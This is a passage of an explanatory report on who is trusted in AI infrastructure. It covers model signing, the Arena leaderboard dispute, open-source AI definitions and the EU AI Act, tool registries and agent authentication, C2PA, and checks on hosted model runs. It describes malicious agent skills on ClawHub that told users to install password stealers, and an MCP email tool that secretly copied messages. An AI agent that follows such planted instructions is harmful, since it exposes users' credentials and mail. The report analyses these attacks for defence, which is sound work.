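| Agents: this tool or visitor is what it seems | Registries of tools, and companies that filter web traffic | Prove control of an account or domain, and sometimes apply | No users for a tool, blocked visits for an agent |
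| Media: this device or program made this file | C2PA, an industry coalition | Pass a review and get a certificate | Viewers see no sign that the source is trusted |

### Origin: who signed the model?

When a Moonshot engineer signs K3 through Sigstore and logs in with Google, Google issues a signed token confirming the engineer's email address. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks this token before certifying the engineer's new signing key. Moonshot then publishes the weights with the signature, the certificate and proof of the entry in Sigstore's public log, following the process in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

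The certificate lasts ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *A Free-to-Use CA For Code Signing*. A developer who checks K3 later uses the log to confirm that the signing happened within those ten minutes. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* refers developers to the project's README, documentation or website for the email address and login provider to expect. K3's README is on Hugging Face, so the developer could still end up relying on the hub.

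Google has a lot of power over this process. If it issued a token for the engineer's address to someone else, that person could get a valid certificate, and Moonshot could find out only from the log.

Sigstore therefore has to choose its login providers carefully. Its *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists logins for people and, for automated systems, providers such as GitHub, GitLab and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under Sigstore's *New IDP Requirements*, a new provider must fill a gap or show significant interest from people other than its own staff. The document acknowledges that requiring outside interest "adds a barrier for smaller IDPs" (identity providers). Sigstore can also remove a provider that is rarely used, for example for only one certificate every few months. Google applies a similar usage test to certificate authorities in Chrome.

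Publishers can avoid this list because, as Maruseac and colleagues explain, the OpenSSF signing format also accepts a company's own certificates, a private copy of Sigstore or a bare key. Moonshot could put a key on its website and sign K3 without Google or Sigstore, but it would have to guard that key for years, and every user would have to find it.

Hubs could also sign the models. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed models as people uploaded them, using each person's Kaggle account as the identity. OpenSSF recommends that hubs become login providers to support this. If Hugging Face did so, publishers would have almost nothing extra to do, and the public log would make it harder to replace a model secretly. But the signature on K3 would prove only that the moonshotai account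 had uploaded it, so users would still depend on Hugging Face's label for that account.

NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue, but checking signatures has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that people who run models still have to set up verification themselves. Leaving a model unsigned therefore has few consequences for its publisher. That would change if popular software began to reject unsigned models, as Chrome rejects certificates that aren't in a public log.

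Even a universal check would miss many of the files people use. People who run models at home usually download a compressed copy that someone else made, and the laboratory's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads, to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. None recorded all the information this requires, partly because the format has no field for the computer setup that produced the file.

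The converter could sign the compressed copy, but a dishonest converter could also sign a sabotaged one. Repeating the conversion is a better check because it doesn't require trusting the converter. Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories that published most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the standard 4-bit files. After working out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the recipe for compressing each part, they reproduced seven of the eight files they targeted on ordinary PC processors.

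Different computers can compress the same weights into slightly different files because they round numbers differently. Liu and Tsai found one compiler setting that removed these differences on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If converters adopted it and published their inputs, anyone could check a compressed copy against the laboratory's signed original. Debian already does something similar for ordinary software, and independent rebuilds now reproduce more than 96% of its packages. Checking a model this way would not detect original weights that someone had tampered with so that an honest conversion produces a harmful model.

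### Quality: who ranks the models?

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before Arena reveals their names. Arena, rather than the visitor, chooses which models appear, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests. On Arena's scale, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

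P = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 11 points raises it to less than 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models appeared less often than its commercial rivals.

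"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only one. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested ten. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a typical error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

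Developers can gain more if the versions differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. A developer who can test both will release the one Arena's visitors prefer, while a developer with one attempt has to guess which one they will prefer.

Arena also gave some models far more exposure. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest rate for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers that serve a model themselves see every question visitors ask it, but those that rely on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data involving their models.

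When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although its code officially listed only 47 as retired. Of those 205 models, 64% were open-weight or fully open source.

Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules weren't clear on this. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

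Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the contests and put the share at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

The dispute over private testing is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage, but reported it as about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said even this would disappear as new votes came in after the release.

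Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. Arena considers that advantage a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, though the best model for Arena's visitors may not be the best for other purposes. Arena's reply doesn't address the problem Willison considers most interesting, which is that developers can hide their unsuccessful versions, so the public doesn't learn how many attempts a high score took.

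Arena's rules are now clearer. Its policy, updated in April 2026, allows all developers to test several versions of a model in private. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy still doesn't require developers to publish the other versions' scores, which was the researchers' first recommendation.

Any ranking based on noisy scores has a milder form of this problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the top-ranked model usually owes its position to luck as well as ability, and proposes correcting the scores and publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model.

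Arena has become a large business that sells evaluations. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and launched an index meant to measure how AI departs from human values (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena could become a judge of safety as well as quality, even though AI developers are among its potential customers. It has a strong reason to protect its reputation, but also a reason not to upset developers who could switch to a more lenient evaluator.

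### Openness: who decides what counts as open source?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI, under which people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, change it and share it. To make this possible, the developer has to provide the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and detailed information about the training data.

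The developer has to describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and list where to get any data that is public or for sale. It doesn't have to provide the data. This was the most disputed part of the definition.

Supporters of the compromise argued that some data can't legally be shared. A hospital that trained a model on patients' records, for example, could publish everything except the records. Supporters also argued that a stricter rule would have excluded nearly every capable model. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, another nonprofit, replied that people can't fully study or rebuild a model without its data. They said that calling a model released without its data open source would weaken a term that used to guarantee access to everything needed to reproduce a program. Meta objected for the opposite reason, and described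 its Llama models as open source although they came with usage restrictions and without the required information about their data.

Each side has a point, because weights resemble both source code and a finished program. A developer can change a model's behaviour by training its weights further, without the original data. But finding out whether a laboratory trained a model on a particular book, or removed certain topics, usually requires that data.

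When the Open Source Initiative (OSI) tested its definition of open-source AI, only a few models passed, including Pythia, OLMo and Google's older T5. Llama 2 and Mixtral failed, although their weights were available. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats that open weights are not the same as open-source AI. It reports that half of the ten most used models in a 2026 Mozilla survey had OSI-approved licences, but that this doesn't mean they meet the definition.

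The OSI can't stop anyone from calling a model open source. The label matters more in the European Union, where open-source models are exempt from part of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that developers of open-source models have to do only the last two. They also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU, which is useful to a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

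The Act doesn't use the OSI's definition:

| What the developer must provide | OSI definition | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Code used for training | Yes | No |
| Information about the training data | Enough to build an equivalent system | A public summary, which other models also need |
| The training data itself | No | No |
| A licence to use, change and share the model | Yes | Yes |

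An open-weight model can therefore qualify for the exemption without being open source in the OSI's sense. The European Commission decides which models qualify. Its 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences would fail because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate agreement.

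Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wrongly relies on the exemption could be fined for the missing documents.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of weights used for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, slightly above the threshold. The largest open-weight models therefore get little from the exemption.

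Few developers on Hugging Face mention the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than five million records up to September 2026, including model descriptions and discussions, and found only about 1,500 that referred to it. Most statements about compliance concerned who was responsible for it, not how the developer had achieved it. The researchers also cite earlier work that found only 37.8% of models on the hub declared a licence that software could read. Without a licence, a developer can't show that a model qualifies, so better records may help small publishers more than a better definition would.

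### Agents: which tools and visitors should be let in?

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, often by calling other software. Its owner has to decide which tools the agent may use, and the websites it visits have to decide whether to admit it.

Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. The MCP project opened a public registry of tools in September 2025. Publishers who log in with GitHub can only use tool names that include their GitHub account name, while those who prove they control a web domain can use names based on that domain. The registry therefore relies on GitHub and the domain name system to verify publishers' identities.

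The registry stores descriptions of tools and links, while the code stays on other sites. It doesn't judge whether the tools are safe, and leaves most of the screening to those sites and to other registries that copy its entries. A company can run its own registry, remove tools it doesn't trust and point its agents there. The designers therefore expected several registries from the beginning.

Open marketplaces have had serious trouble with malware. In 2025 someone published an email tool called postmark-mcp, imitating a genuine email service. Fifteen versions worked normally, and the sixteenth secretly copied every message to an outside address. A signature wouldn't have revealed the change, since the same publisher released all the versions.

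The problem was much larger on ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. These add-ons, called skills, are folders of instructions and scripts. At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. Many included instructions to install a supposedly necessary program that stole users' passwords, much like the script in the fake Privacy Filter.

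OpenClaw responded by sending skills to VirusTotal, a scanning service owned by Google. It automatically approved skills that passed the scan and blocked those flagged as malicious. The marketplace stayed open to new publishers, but Google's scanner now influenced which skills reached users. The decision is hard to fault, since the alternative at the time was to let users install malware.

Signatures can help with narrower problems. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes signing a skill's whole folder in the model-signing format, so that users can detect a changed script. But a Sigstore signature is the same wherever someone downloads the package, so it shows who signed the package but not which registry supplied it, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. A company that wants its agents to use only tools from its own screened registry therefore needs another check.

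Websites face the opposite problem, because they receive visits from agents they know nothing about. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth lets agents identify themselves. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the agent signs each request. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. This is more reliable than the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can copy, or its internet address, which may change or be shared by many users.

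Any website can do this check without a central list. But domains are cheap, so a spammer could register a thousand and sign every request correctly. Each signature would show which domain was responsible, but not whether the website should admit the agent. This is the problem Douceur described. Websites have to keep track of how each domain behaves or rely on someone who does.

Cloudflare is in a good position to vouch for AI agents, since about a fifth of websites use its services. In August 2025 it began to recognise "signed agents" as a separate category, starting with agents from companies such as OpenAI and Block. Operators applied to Cloudflare to join. Website owners could still make their own rules, but most use the settings their provider recommends.

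Critics saw this as gatekeeping. The essay *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers* (2025) objected to a single company running a list of approved visitors for the open web, and argued that agents should be able to identify themselves through open protocols without registering with anyone. A student who runs an open-source agent on a laptop has a much weaker case for being listed than OpenAI does. If enough websites rejected unlisted agents, people would have to use an agent from an approved company.

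Cloudflare's defenders can argue that website owners have always been free to block visitors, and that many are struggling with unwanted automated traffic. This is a good reason to let websites refuse agents, but a weaker reason to let one company decide which agents qualify, particularly since that company also sells services to people who build agents.

### Media: where did this picture come from?

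The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording the history of images, video, audio and documents in signed records called Content Credentials. A camera that follows the standard attaches a record with a hash of the photograph. An editing program can add its own record of the changes, and an AI image generator can attach one stating that the picture is synthetic.

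A program that checks the record relies on a list of accepted certificate authorities. C2PA (2025) compares this arrangement to the one behind secure websites. For some time, the coalition kept an unofficial list, which included many early users.

A formal conformance program replaced it in 2025. In *Raising the bar for trust*, the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, compared the program to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi products. There are separate lists for products that create records, products that check them, certificate authorities, and services that confirm when someone signed a file.

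To get on the list, a company signs a legal agreement, supplies evidence such as diagrams of its product, and answers questions from the program's staff, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. It can then get a signing certificate from a listed authority. The checks were light at first. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that companies initially had to declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because full audits would have delayed the launch.

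The coalition froze the old list on January 1, 2026. Certificates on it remain valid until they expire, but nobody can add new ones. Programs may still accept the old list, although the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* encourages them to switch. In March 2026, *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) noted that companies such as Sony and TikTok were already signing content while the new system for deciding whom to trust lagged behind.

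C2PA says anyone may use its standard without joining the coalition, but a product must pass the review to get an approved signing certificate and a place on the official list. This is harder for a free, open-source image editor than for a camera. A camera maker can lock the signing key inside a chip, but an editor that runs on people's own computers has nowhere safe to keep a shared key, because they can inspect and rebuild every part of it. A photographer who edits a picture with it may lose the recognised record, even if the changes are honest.

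New rules could make this exclusion more serious. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that generators already on the market had until December 2 to comply. The Act doesn't require C2PA's standard, and developers could use a watermark instead, but those looking for an established method will find C2PA's attractive. Its list will then matter to more people.

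A valid record also doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, because a photographer can stage a scene in front of an approved camera. A missing record proves nothing either, since many websites remove records when people upload files. The list shows which products can be trusted to sign records, so a newsroom would still need another way to know who took the picture.

News organisations have built their own list, the *Origin Verified News Publishers List*, through IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. The list contains certificates belonging to publishers whose identity IPTC has checked. It includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, which use certificates from an outside authority. A program can check this list alongside C2PA's.

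### Which of them could have kept several lists?

Quality is the area where several lists could most easily coexist. Someone choosing a model can compare three rankings, and a bad one does little damage if the other two disagree with it. Anyone can publish a new test, and many people do. Rankings based on public votes are harder to copy because they need a large audience. Yupp, a rival that also let people compare models for free, attracted more than 1.3 million users but closed on March 31, 2026, because it couldn't find enough demand for its paid service, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Arena's position therefore owes more to its audience and its business than to any need for a single judge. Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts evaluation among the resources that could be managed jointly by the people who depend on them.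 This would at least give Arena's voters a say in its rules.

When claims are about identity, a longer list of trusted authorities can be dangerous, as it is in browsers. A careless authority on C2PA's list could certify a dishonest product. IPTC limits this risk by vouching only for news publishers, so a mistake on its list wouldn't make a fake camera look genuine.

Sigstore has room to admit more login providers than its rules suggest. A developer who checks K3 has to name the login provider as well as the email address. If Sigstore admitted a small provider with poor security, an attacker could impersonate that provider's users but couldn't produce a signature that appeared to come through Google. The damage would be limited to the people who had chosen the weak provider. Sigstore still has good reasons to demand reliable service, but it has less reason than a browser to reject a provider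 for having few users.

Openness already has two definitions, which coexist because they serve different purposes. The Open Source Initiative can keep a demanding standard for people who want to study and rebuild models, while the European Commission applies a looser one to decide which developers are exempt from some paperwork. Only the question of exemption needs a single answer, because developers have to know whether they can be fined.

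Registries of tools for AI agents can multiply, since each company can choose the one whose screening it prefers, and a tool can easily appear in several. Lists of agents approved to visit websites are more likely to concentrate. A website has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to admit an agent, and the best evidence is how that agent has behaved on other websites. A company that already handles traffic for millions of sites can see that behaviour, while a new competitor can't. Websites could instead share their records through a common body, but someone would have to decide whose reports to believe, because a spammer could run a thousand websites that praise their own agents.

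## Can AI computation be checked without a trusted party?

Rankings of models and lists of approved agents depend on someone's judgement. In contrast, anyone with Kimi K3's weights and enough computing power can check whether a hosting company ran K3 on a developer's question by repeating the computation. Developers who rent K3 usually lack that computing power. Hardware attestation lets them trust the chipmaker instead. Three other methods try to avoid that trust: two hosts can check each other, a panel of strangers can vote, or the host can supply a mathematical proof.

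### Settling a dispute one step at a time

In refereed delegation, the developer sends the same job to two hosts. If the results match, the developer accepts them. If they differ, a referee, which can be the developer's own laptop, finds out which host is wrong without redoing the whole job.

Suppose the job has a million steps and both hosts start from the same state. Each host can produce a hash of its memory after any step. The referee asks both for the hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the hosts diverged later. If they differ, the hosts diverged at or before that step. The referee repeats this on the remaining half. Each round halves the range, so after about 20 rounds (2^20 is slightly more than a million) a single step remains, which both hosts began in the same state and finished in different ones. The referee runs that step to find out whether one host or both got it wrong.

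Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method for ordinary programs in 2013. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, adapted it to AI in *Verde* (2025). The paper focuses on training, but the method also covers running a finished model.

Verde's first change is to hash the training state only at checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion weights, hashing the full state takes about 15 seconds, which is too slow to do after every step. The hosts therefore save up to 100 checkpoints, send the referee all the hashes at once, and rerun only the stretch where they first disagree, with finer checkpoints. Finding the first disputed step among a million takes three rounds, because each round narrows the search 100-fold. The hosts repeat about 1% of the job but need a few terabytes of storage. With 20 checkpoints at a time, they need only a few hundred gigabytes, but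 they repeat up to 6% of the job and take five rounds.

One training step of a large model is still too much for a laptop, so Verde narrows the dispute again. A step consists of a fixed sequence of operations, mostly matrix multiplications. Each host lists these operations with hashes of the numbers that went into and came out of each one, and the referee looks for the first difference between the lists:

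- If the hosts list different operations, the referee checks the model's design, which the developer specified.
- If they list different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the checkpoint or the earlier operation on which both hosts agreed.
- If they list the same inputs and different outputs, the referee carries out that one operation.

The last case takes about a hundredth of the computing resources the whole model needs. The hosts can't alter their lists during the dispute, because each checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from the list.

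All of this assumes that two honest hosts get exactly the same numbers, and normally they don't. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time and ends at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, so a referee could rule against an honest host only because its GPU differs from the other host's. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that forces every GPU to add in the same order.

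| Model and GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train or fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, NVIDIA T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| 1 billion weights, NVIDIA A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| 8 billion weights, NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% |

Because two hosts do the work, getting an answer from the 8-billion-weight model takes about four times as much computing as an ordinary run. That is much less than a mathematical proof would take, but the tests covered only 32-bit arithmetic on single NVIDIA GPUs. K3 needs many GPUs, a case Arun and colleagues left to future work.

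The developer also has to assume that at least one of the two hosts is honest, because if both return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to referee. Two hosts that rent machines in the same data centre could fail together, and one owner could run both hosts under different company names, which is a small Sybil attack. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough hosts who are unlikely to collude, and that somebody has to pay them for the extra work.

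### Asking a panel to vote

Several decentralized computing networks rely on votes. In the design that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, tested, a blockchain (a shared public record) holds the rules and the payments. A job goes through six steps:

1. Each host registers, puts down a deposit and records the hash of the model it runs.
2. A scheduler draws one host and several verifiers at random, in a way that lets anyone confirm the draw.
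3. The host answers the question and publishes hashes of its intermediate results.
4. Each verifier recomputes those results and commits to a vote without revealing it.
5. A second random draw picks a few positions in the results, and each verifier must reveal the numbers it got there. A verifier who skipped the work won't have them.
6. The majority decides, and those who voted against it lose part of their deposit.

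Checking a model's answer takes much less work than writing it. The model writes one word fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on those before it. A verifier already has the whole answer, so its GPU can process every fragment at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the original work. In their timings for a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was higher, at 2.6%, because the verifiers' pass took 33 milliseconds and the answer took 1,278.

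The weak point is the draw. Suppose a third of a large pool of verifiers is dishonest and the scheduler picks five. The dishonest ones have a majority if there are three, four or five of them:

10 × (1/3)³ × (2/3)² + 5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ = 51/243 ≈ 21%

A larger panel makes this less likely but costs more:

| Verifiers on the panel | Chance of a dishonest majority | Cost of checking, at 1% per verifier |
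|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 5% of the original work |
| 15 | 8.8% | 15% |
| 25 | 4.2% | 25% |
| 51 | 0.7% | 51% |
| 101 | 0.03% | 101% |

With 101 verifiers, the network uses more resources to check the answer than to produce it. Larger panels also help only if most of the pool is honest. If 45% of the pool is dishonest, dishonest verifiers control 41% of five-member panels and 16% of 101-member panels. If 55% is dishonest, they control 59% and 84%.

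Wang and colleagues therefore start with a small panel and allow one appeal to a larger one. In their example, an accepted host earns 6 and a rejected host loses 2. An appeal costs 8, which the host gets back, along with the reward, if it wins. A host that appeals and loses is down 10. Appealing is worthwhile when

6p − 10(1 − p) > −2

where p is the chance of winning. This simplifies to p > 1/2, so honest hosts should appeal and cheats should not, as long as most of the pool is honest. With a third of the pool dishonest, their formula calls for 83 verifiers to keep the chance of a wrong second verdict below 1%. The formula is cautious, since the table shows that 51 would do. An outvoted verifier can also ask for a second vote, but the example sets out the costs and refunds only for hosts. That leaves a gap where a dishonest panel approves a bad answer, because a cheating host has no reason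 to appeal against its own success.

The verifiers can't demand identical numbers because they have different GPUs, so they accept small deviations. In tests on one model and ten machines, the chosen limits caught 99.85% of attacks, including hosts that ran a compressed copy of the model, and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. If one answer in a thousand were a cheat, a single verifier with these error rates would flag nearly all of the 1,000 cheats in a million answers, along with about 19,000 honest answers. A panel's vote would remove most of these false alarms if the verifiers erred independently, but fewer if they shared one kind of GPU and the host had another.

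Gaia, a network of people who run models on their own computers, checks hosts by comparing their answers instead of recomputing them. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin et al., 2025) describes how validators put the same questions to every host in a group, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and flag hosts whose answers are far from the rest. This method assumes that most of the group is honest. If 600 of 1,000 hosts secretly ran a cheaper model, the 400 honest ones would be the outliers.

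In the main experiment, three models each answered 20 factual questions 25 times. Yuan and colleagues report that the distance between two models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the variation within one model. This ratio overstates the gap because the distance adds up differences across all 1,536 numbers that represent an answer, while the variation is an average per number. One model's answers vary by about 0.24 when measured the same way as the distance, while the models' averages were 0.16 to 0.31 apart. Validators would probably need many answers from each host to be sure which model it runs. The experiment also didn't include a compressed copy of the right model, the substitution a host has most reason to try.

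Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, apply voting to a harder question, whether a model's reasoning is sound. Their system splits the reasoning into small pieces, sends simple calculations to programs, harder steps to other AI models and the hardest to people, and weights the votes by each voter's deposit. They prove that it gives correct verdicts if no more than 30% of participants are hostile, under assumptions about how often each kind of voter errs. In tests it reached 72.4% accuracy, 4 to 18 points above the alternatives. Voting protects against bribed judges, but honest judges can still get hard questions wrong.

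### Replacing the rerun with a proof

Panels and referees check a computation by repeating some of it. A proof can make this repetition unnecessary, because checking a calculation can take far less effort than doing it.

A developer can check a host's multiplication of two tables of numbers without redoing it. Suppose the first table has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host returns 51 in place of 50. The developer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies the second table by them, which gives 28 and 38. Multiplying the first table by 28 and 38 gives 104 and 236. Multiplying the host's product by 2 and 3 should give the same pair but gives 104 and 239, so the product is wrong. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion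 for redoing the work the usual way. A host that can't predict the random numbers can get a false product past the check only by luck.

Zero-knowledge proofs carry this idea much further. Software turns the model's whole calculation into a long list of equations, and someone publishes a short fingerprint of the weights. The host runs the model, records every intermediate value, and builds a short proof that it knows values that satisfy the equations and match the fingerprint. The developer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the answer. The proof reveals nothing else, so a host could even keep its weights secret, but for an open-weight model such as K3 it matters more that the proof is short.

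AI computation can be proved correct without assuming an honest host or an honest majority, but the proofs take too much computing for everyday use. Arun and colleagues report that proving one pass through a model with 125 million weights takes over a minute, that proving one training step takes about 15 minutes, and that a proof requires at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work it checks. Yuan and colleagues cite 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights and put the multiple at only about 100. Both teams take their figures for running a model from the same 2024 research, so the multiple is uncertain, but even the lower one is too high for everyday use.

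The cost of proofs is falling. Wang and colleagues list a newer tool that uses GPUs to build proofs 54 to 158 times faster. If a proof costs 10,000 times as much as the answer, the full 158-fold gain would reduce that to about 63 times. That could be worthwhile for a medical or legal decision, or for spot checks of one answer in 1,000, which would add about 6% to the total cost.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that a host could fake a proof if the model is open source, but this is a mistake, because the proof's security comes from the mathematics and doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. A better objection is that many proof systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret random numbers once and must then destroy them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Groups usually share this job so that the setup is secure if at least one participant is honest, and some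 proof systems need no trusted setup.

None of the three methods protects the developer's documents from the host. Refereed delegation exposes them to two hosts, and voting exposes them to a panel. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the documents from whoever checks it, but the host that generates the proof has to read them. A developer with confidential documents would still want an enclave, and would then have to trust the chipmaker.

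### When the model's maker does the checking

Few hosts offer proofs or referees today. The company that made a model may instead test the hosts that serve it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 by comparing their answers with those of its own service.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests, some of which should lead the model to call a tool, such as a search engine, and others to reply directly. The score combines the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's own service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Model outputs are partly random, so Moonshot ran the test on its own service several times. For one version of K2, its service averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. In November 2025, two of 14 other deployments fell short, Groq with 69.5% and Nebius with 50.6%. For K2 Thinking, the pass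 mark was 73%, and NovitaAI missed it with 72.2%.

An honest host can still run a model badly. A contributor to vLLM, a program many hosts use to run models, at first got only 218 valid tool calls from Moonshot's model, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the gap to three incompatibilities between vLLM and Moonshot's files. In the worst, vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. Moonshot quickly corrected its files, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

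The score for choosing the right moment to call a tool then reached 83.6%, a clear pass. But 24% of the calls still broke the required format, often because the model tried to call a tool the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. Hosts therefore had to match a service that combined the published weights with software only Moonshot had, although Moonshot was working with vLLM to add it. A refereed check would have compared each host with the weights alone.

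Other people can run these tests. EvalScope, a separate testing tool, has a built-in version called *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, though it uses Moonshot's answers as the standard. Independent testers can also choose their own standard. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that in 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics and found surprising differences.

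Moonshot's position is stronger with K3 because the licence gives it some control over who may host the model. Under the terms on Hugging Face, a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. K2's licence only asked large users to display the model's name (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). By late July 2026, seven hosts were offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot has also sought a share of cloud companies' revenue from the model, according to *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* (Outlook Business).

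A large host may therefore need Moonshot's permission, pay it a share of the revenue, compete with it for customers and appear in its published test results. Moonshot's help with vLLM suggests that it wants hosts to pass. Still, a host that scored just below the passing mark after a dispute over fees could appeal only to Moonshot. Outsiders couldn't fully repeat the test, because Moonshot published only half of the tool-calling requests.

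### Who still has to be believed?

The decentralized networks don't have a Moonshot in the middle, but their designs leave several positions of power.

Someone chooses the reference that verifiers check a host against. In Wang and colleagues' network, verifiers compare a host with a registered hash. This can confirm that the host ran the model with that hash, but not that a model registered as K3 is really K3. In Gaia, the owner of each group specifies the model, writes the test questions, and approves new hosts, though Yuan and colleagues suggest that validators could take over the approvals.

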